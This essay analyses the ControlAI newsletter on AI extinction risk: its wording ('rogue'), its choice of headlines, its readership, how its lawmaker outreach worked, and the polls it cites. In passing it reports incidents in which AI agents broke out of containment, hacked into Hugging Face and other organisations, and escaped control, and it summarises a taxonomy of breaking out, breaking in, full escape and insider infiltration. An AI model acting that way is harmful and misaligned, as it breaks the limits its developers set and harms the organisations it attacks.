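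ControlAI does slip once, when it introduces the Hugging Face attack in the August issue. It writes that the AIs did it "all by themselves, without anyone knowing about it or telling them to". Higgins's complaint applies here because, although nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, "all by themselves" leaves out the company's decision to relax its safeguards for the test.

The alternatives to "rogue" are not obviously better. OpenAI prefers "misaligned", which the report on Euronext's site explains as "industry-talk for rogue behavior". Few people outside the field would realise from "misaligned agent activity" that a break-in had occurred. Deccan Chronicle's summary of the Reuters report refers to the "accidental hacking" of Hugging Face, and "accidental" excuses OpenAI far more than "rogue" does.

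Other sources also use the word "rogue". Holt (2026) reports, in *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, that Wikimedia is "deeply concerned" about "'rogue' AI agents". Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, uses the word without qualification, while Wikimedia and Nolan put it in quotation marks, as a term they have borrowed and do not quite endorse. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, doubts that the models have "gone rogue" but thinks the incidents could prove a turning point in how organisations see AI risk. The word is common enough that readers will recognise it, but it can still mislead them.

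Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI safety, distinguishes four things an AI agent might do: break *out* of the environment meant to hold it, break *in* to other people's systems, escape fully and run somewhere its developer cannot shut it down, or infiltrate an organisation as an insider. Agents have done the first two but not the others. "Rogue" covers all four, so a reader learns that an agent did something unauthorised but not how far it went.

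This matters most when ControlAI adds a stronger image. The word "fleet" in "Swarm Chasers Contact Rogue AI Fleet" suggests AIs beyond anyone's reach, which would be a full escape in Sourbut's sense. But in the opening lines, investigators have tracked down a Chinese AI company's agents and interviewed them about their tasks. Someone presumably set those tasks, so although the case may still be alarming, those lines don't describe a full escape. Bilge and Miotti do better in the August text, where they write that the agents "broke out of containment" and "hacked into" another company. These phrases are as vivid as "rogue" and also describe what happened.

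### What gets a headline

Accurate reports can still give a lopsided picture if the editors choose only one kind of news. Reletter listed these five consecutive headlines in early November 2026, here with the oldest first:

| Headline | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Breaking: OpenAI's Rogue AIs Hit Over 100 Organizations | Harm |
| Wikipedia Hit by Rogue AI Attack | Harm |
| Swarm Chasers Contact Rogue AI Fleet | Danger, though people had found the agents |
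| AI Finds Critical Security Flaws in Software Underpinning the Internet | Danger, or possibly a benefit |
| Rogue AI Agents Attack Indian Organizations | Harm |

Three of the five report harm and two report a danger. None is about progress in policy, and none presents AI as useful.

ControlAI's headline about security flaws concerns PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The newsletter treats the AI's discovery as a threat, opening with a warning about "one of the most serious families of software vulnerabilities ever discovered". The headline could instead have presented it as good news, because an AI that finds a serious flaw helps the public if the maintainers can repair it before criminals use it. Both readings are reasonable, and the better one depends on how fast websites install the repair.

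Five headlines are too few to establish a habit. Even if one headline in four were normally about something other than harm or danger, five in a row about harm or danger would still occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. October was also an unusual month. OpenAI's disclosure, Wikimedia's findings and the Indian warning all came within about two weeks, and any newsletter on AI risk would have covered them. The August issue links to four earlier ones, all about dangers, but Bilge and Miotti chose those to support an argument about danger, so adding them would not make the sample fairer.

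Headlines also omit what appears later in an issue. A sample that included one of ControlAI's separate poll posts would look more mixed.

Leaving out AI's benefits is not much of a fault in a newsletter about extinction risk. Leaving out policy news is odder, because ControlAI asks its readers to press for new laws, and there was some to report that autumn. According to Benton, members of the European Parliament responded to the DseWiki case by calling on the EU's AI Office to "use its new powers" against the risks from agents, instead of relying on companies to report on themselves.

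## Who reads it and what it achieves

The newsletter had over 121,000 subscribers on March 20, 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its front page. That is a lot for a publication about AI risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* had over 23,000 in May, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, said in November that its monthly newsletter had more than 40,000.

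*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives a larger figure for ControlAI's mailing list, more than 200,000 in about May 2026. This figure probably includes people who left an address on the campaign's website but never subscribed on Substack, since a single list would have had to grow by two thirds in roughly seven weeks.

### Where the readers come from

ControlAI includes a newsletter sign-up form on its web pages for writing to lawmakers. It also links to the newsletter in its Bluesky profile, and in November 2025 it had an issue pinned to the top of its feed there. The Center for AI Safety recommends the newsletter on Substack, so some people probably get both organizations' newsletters.

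Video may bring in more people than any of these. ControlAI counts 14 videos between December 2024 and January 2026, made with creators whose channels have a combined total of more than 20 million subscribers. Its home page links to the newsletter with the words "We inform millions of people". The newsletter's 121,000 subscribers can be only a small part of those millions, and most of the others presumably saw a video. Outsiders can only guess how many subscribers came by each route, though ControlAI may know.

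About a quarter of the 200,000 people on the mailing list are in the UK and the rest are in the US, according to the outreach assessment. The split must be approximate, since ControlAI also campaigns in Canada and Germany and surely has a few readers there. There is no public information about readers' ages, jobs or politics. Many were probably worried about AI before they subscribed, because anyone who finds the sign-up form under a letter to an MP came to that page to write to their MP. Bilge and Miotti still explain the basics of AI training in their issues, so they seem to expect some newcomers.

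### How many of them read it

Eight days after it came out, the poll issue of March 12, 2026 had 161 likes, equal to about 0.13% of the newsletter's 121,000 subscribers. The five issues listed on Reletter's *ControlAI* page in early November had between 74 and 146 likes each, or 0.06% to 0.12% of the March subscriber count. The true shares are lower if the list has grown since March.

These percentages are a very poor measure of readership. Subscribers can read the whole email without leaving a public trace, and people who never subscribed can like an issue on the web. The subscriber count overstates readership because it includes people who signed up but have since ignored the emails. Together, the figures are consistent with anywhere from a few hundred readers to more than 100,000.

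The open rate would narrow this down, but Substack shows it only to the publisher. It would also be a rough figure, because newsletter software usually detects an open when the email loads a tiny image, and some mail programs load the image even if no one looks at the message.

Likes are more useful for comparing issues. Of the five autumn issues, the ones about Wikipedia and OpenAI had the most likes, and the one about a Chinese company's agents had the fewest. Age explains only part of this, because the newest of the five, on the attacks in India, already had more likes than the two before it. Readers may respond more to names they know. The poll issue had more likes than any of the five, although it reported no attack.

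### From the email to the lawmaker

The link to the tools for contacting lawmakers includes a tag that identifies the newsletter issue, but ControlAI does not seem to have published how many readers click the link.

On ControlAI's *How You Can Help* page, visitors select their location and choose between an email, a letter and a phone call. The process has three steps and should take one to three minutes. People with five minutes a week to spare can sign up for small regular tasks on a separate site, MicroCommit.

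In the UK, readers can enter their postcode into ControlAI's *Write to your MP* tool, which generates an email to their local MP. *Mail your MP* does the same with a paper letter, which ControlAI prints and posts. For readers outside the UK and US, *Write to your representative* on the older website offered only a template to copy and send. The template opens with "I hope this email finds you well" and then cites warnings of extinction from company leaders and experts. Ready-made text lets people send a letter in one minute, but an office that receives the same letter twenty times will soon recognise a campaign.

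ControlAI reports that more than 30,000 people in the US and UK used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2026, an average of over five each. An American has three members of Congress and a Briton has one MP, so many of these people must have written more than once.

Even if all 30,000 had come from the newsletter, they would amount to only a quarter of its March subscribers. The real share is smaller, since people also reach the tools from videos, social media and the home page. Some people wrote to their MP first and then subscribed through the form on the same page, so subscribers who have written to a lawmaker did not necessarily do so because the newsletter persuaded them.

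### What won over the lawmakers

ControlAI's best-documented result is a statement signed by UK politicians. It had over 90 supporters in November 2025 and passed 100 in December, as California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported. By May 5, 2026 it had 125, with 93 in the Westminster parliament and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The group's home page still listed "over 125" in August.

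The statement is milder than the newsletter. It cites the experts' warning about extinction and adds that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". But it calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, so a politician could sign it and still oppose a ban.

On its home page, ControlAI writes that lawmakers support the campaign "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". This appears near a button for contacting a representative, so ControlAI has a reason to make the messages sound effective. The outreach assessment gives them a much smaller part. It estimates that the more than 10,000 emails sent by UK subscribers won, on their own, about five to ten of the 125 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Face-to-face or online briefings were far more effective. Nearly half of the politicians who were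 briefed and did not already support the campaign signed afterwards.

Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, wrote the assessment and gave ControlAI the opportunity to comment on the draft. They disclose this, but they are not neutral. Their closeness to the campaign would give them a reason to exaggerate its overall results, though they had less reason to exaggerate the effect of the emails, because the article argues for funding briefings. The estimate also leaves out indirect effects. For example, an MP who has received ten letters about superintelligence may be more willing to accept a meeting, and the MP's signature would then be attributed to the briefing.

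The US figures also suggest that messages alone do not achieve much. If British subscribers sent little more than 10,000 emails, most of the 160,000 messages must have gone to Congress. Yet for the US the assessment reports only meetings, with 18 members of Congress and with staff at more than 90 congressional offices, and gives no number of supporters. A likely reason for the weaker US results is that ControlAI had little more than one full-time person briefing politicians in Washington, compared with about three in the UK.

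Canada is a better test, because ControlAI won support there with hardly any Canadians on its mailing list. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) describes the author's first year leading the group's work there. Since July 2025, Ishual has briefed over 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of the Canadian parliament, for at least half an hour each. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support a statement released in June 2026. The newsletter seems unlikely to have contributed much to this.

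A smaller share of briefed lawmakers became public supporters in Canada than in the UK. Pressure from constituents might explain part of the gap, but the Canadian campaign aims to prohibit superintelligence, which is harder for a politician to support than regulation.

The newsletter may matter more later. In their assessment, lgonza and a co-author warn that many campaigns win sign-ups but stall before changing policy. They point out that the campaigns they compared that did change the law or the constitution also had many ordinary supporters, and they list the newsletter as one of ControlAI's ways of finding some. Their clearest example is the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign in which about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs before Parliament passed the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's mailing list is about that size, but only about 50,000 subscribers live in the UK, and they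 have sent about 10,000 emails.

By September 2026, the UK campaign had moved from seeking regulation to seeking a ban on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by Alex Sobel that would impose one. Sobel supports ControlAI, which helped him draft an amendment in March to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

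According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. But lawmakers had other reasons to act by then. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the British and American bills with growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. AI agents had escaped over the summer, and MPs could have read about that danger in the newspapers.

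### The poll of March 2026

Lawmakers also want to know what voters think, and the March 12 issue covered a poll under the headline "New Poll: People Don't Want Superintelligence". The poll was almost certainly the one in Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), published that month. It tested the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which both ControlAI and Miotti endorse. The issue's subheading, "Artificial intelligence should serve humanity, not the reverse", also appears word for word in *AI Should Serve Humanity, NOT Replace or Endanger It*, a page on a Malaysian consumer website that follows the declaration's opening. The subheading is therefore a slogan from the campaign behind the poll, though readers could easily mistake it for something the respondents said.

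The institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on February 19 and 20, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. It asked whether they agreed that developing superintelligence should be prohibited until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably. Of the respondents, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 22% took neither side.

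The majority is far too large for the margin of error to matter, but the headline omits the condition that the prohibition would last only until scientists can make superintelligence safe. Someone who supports that may want superintelligence to be built once it is safe. "People" is also a broad word for likely voters in one country. Respondents tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a survey offers no alternative.

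A second poll shows how much the alternatives matter. For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely US voters in June to choose between two approaches at a time:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| An outright ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or an outright ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

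Far more voters chose a ban than chose doing nothing, but three times as many chose mandatory standards as chose a ban. The two polls do not contradict each other, partly because the ban in the June poll covered "more-powerful AI" in general, which would include many systems well short of superintelligence. Still, the binding regulation requested in ControlAI's statement for UK politicians is closer to what most of these voters chose than the prohibition in the newsletter is.
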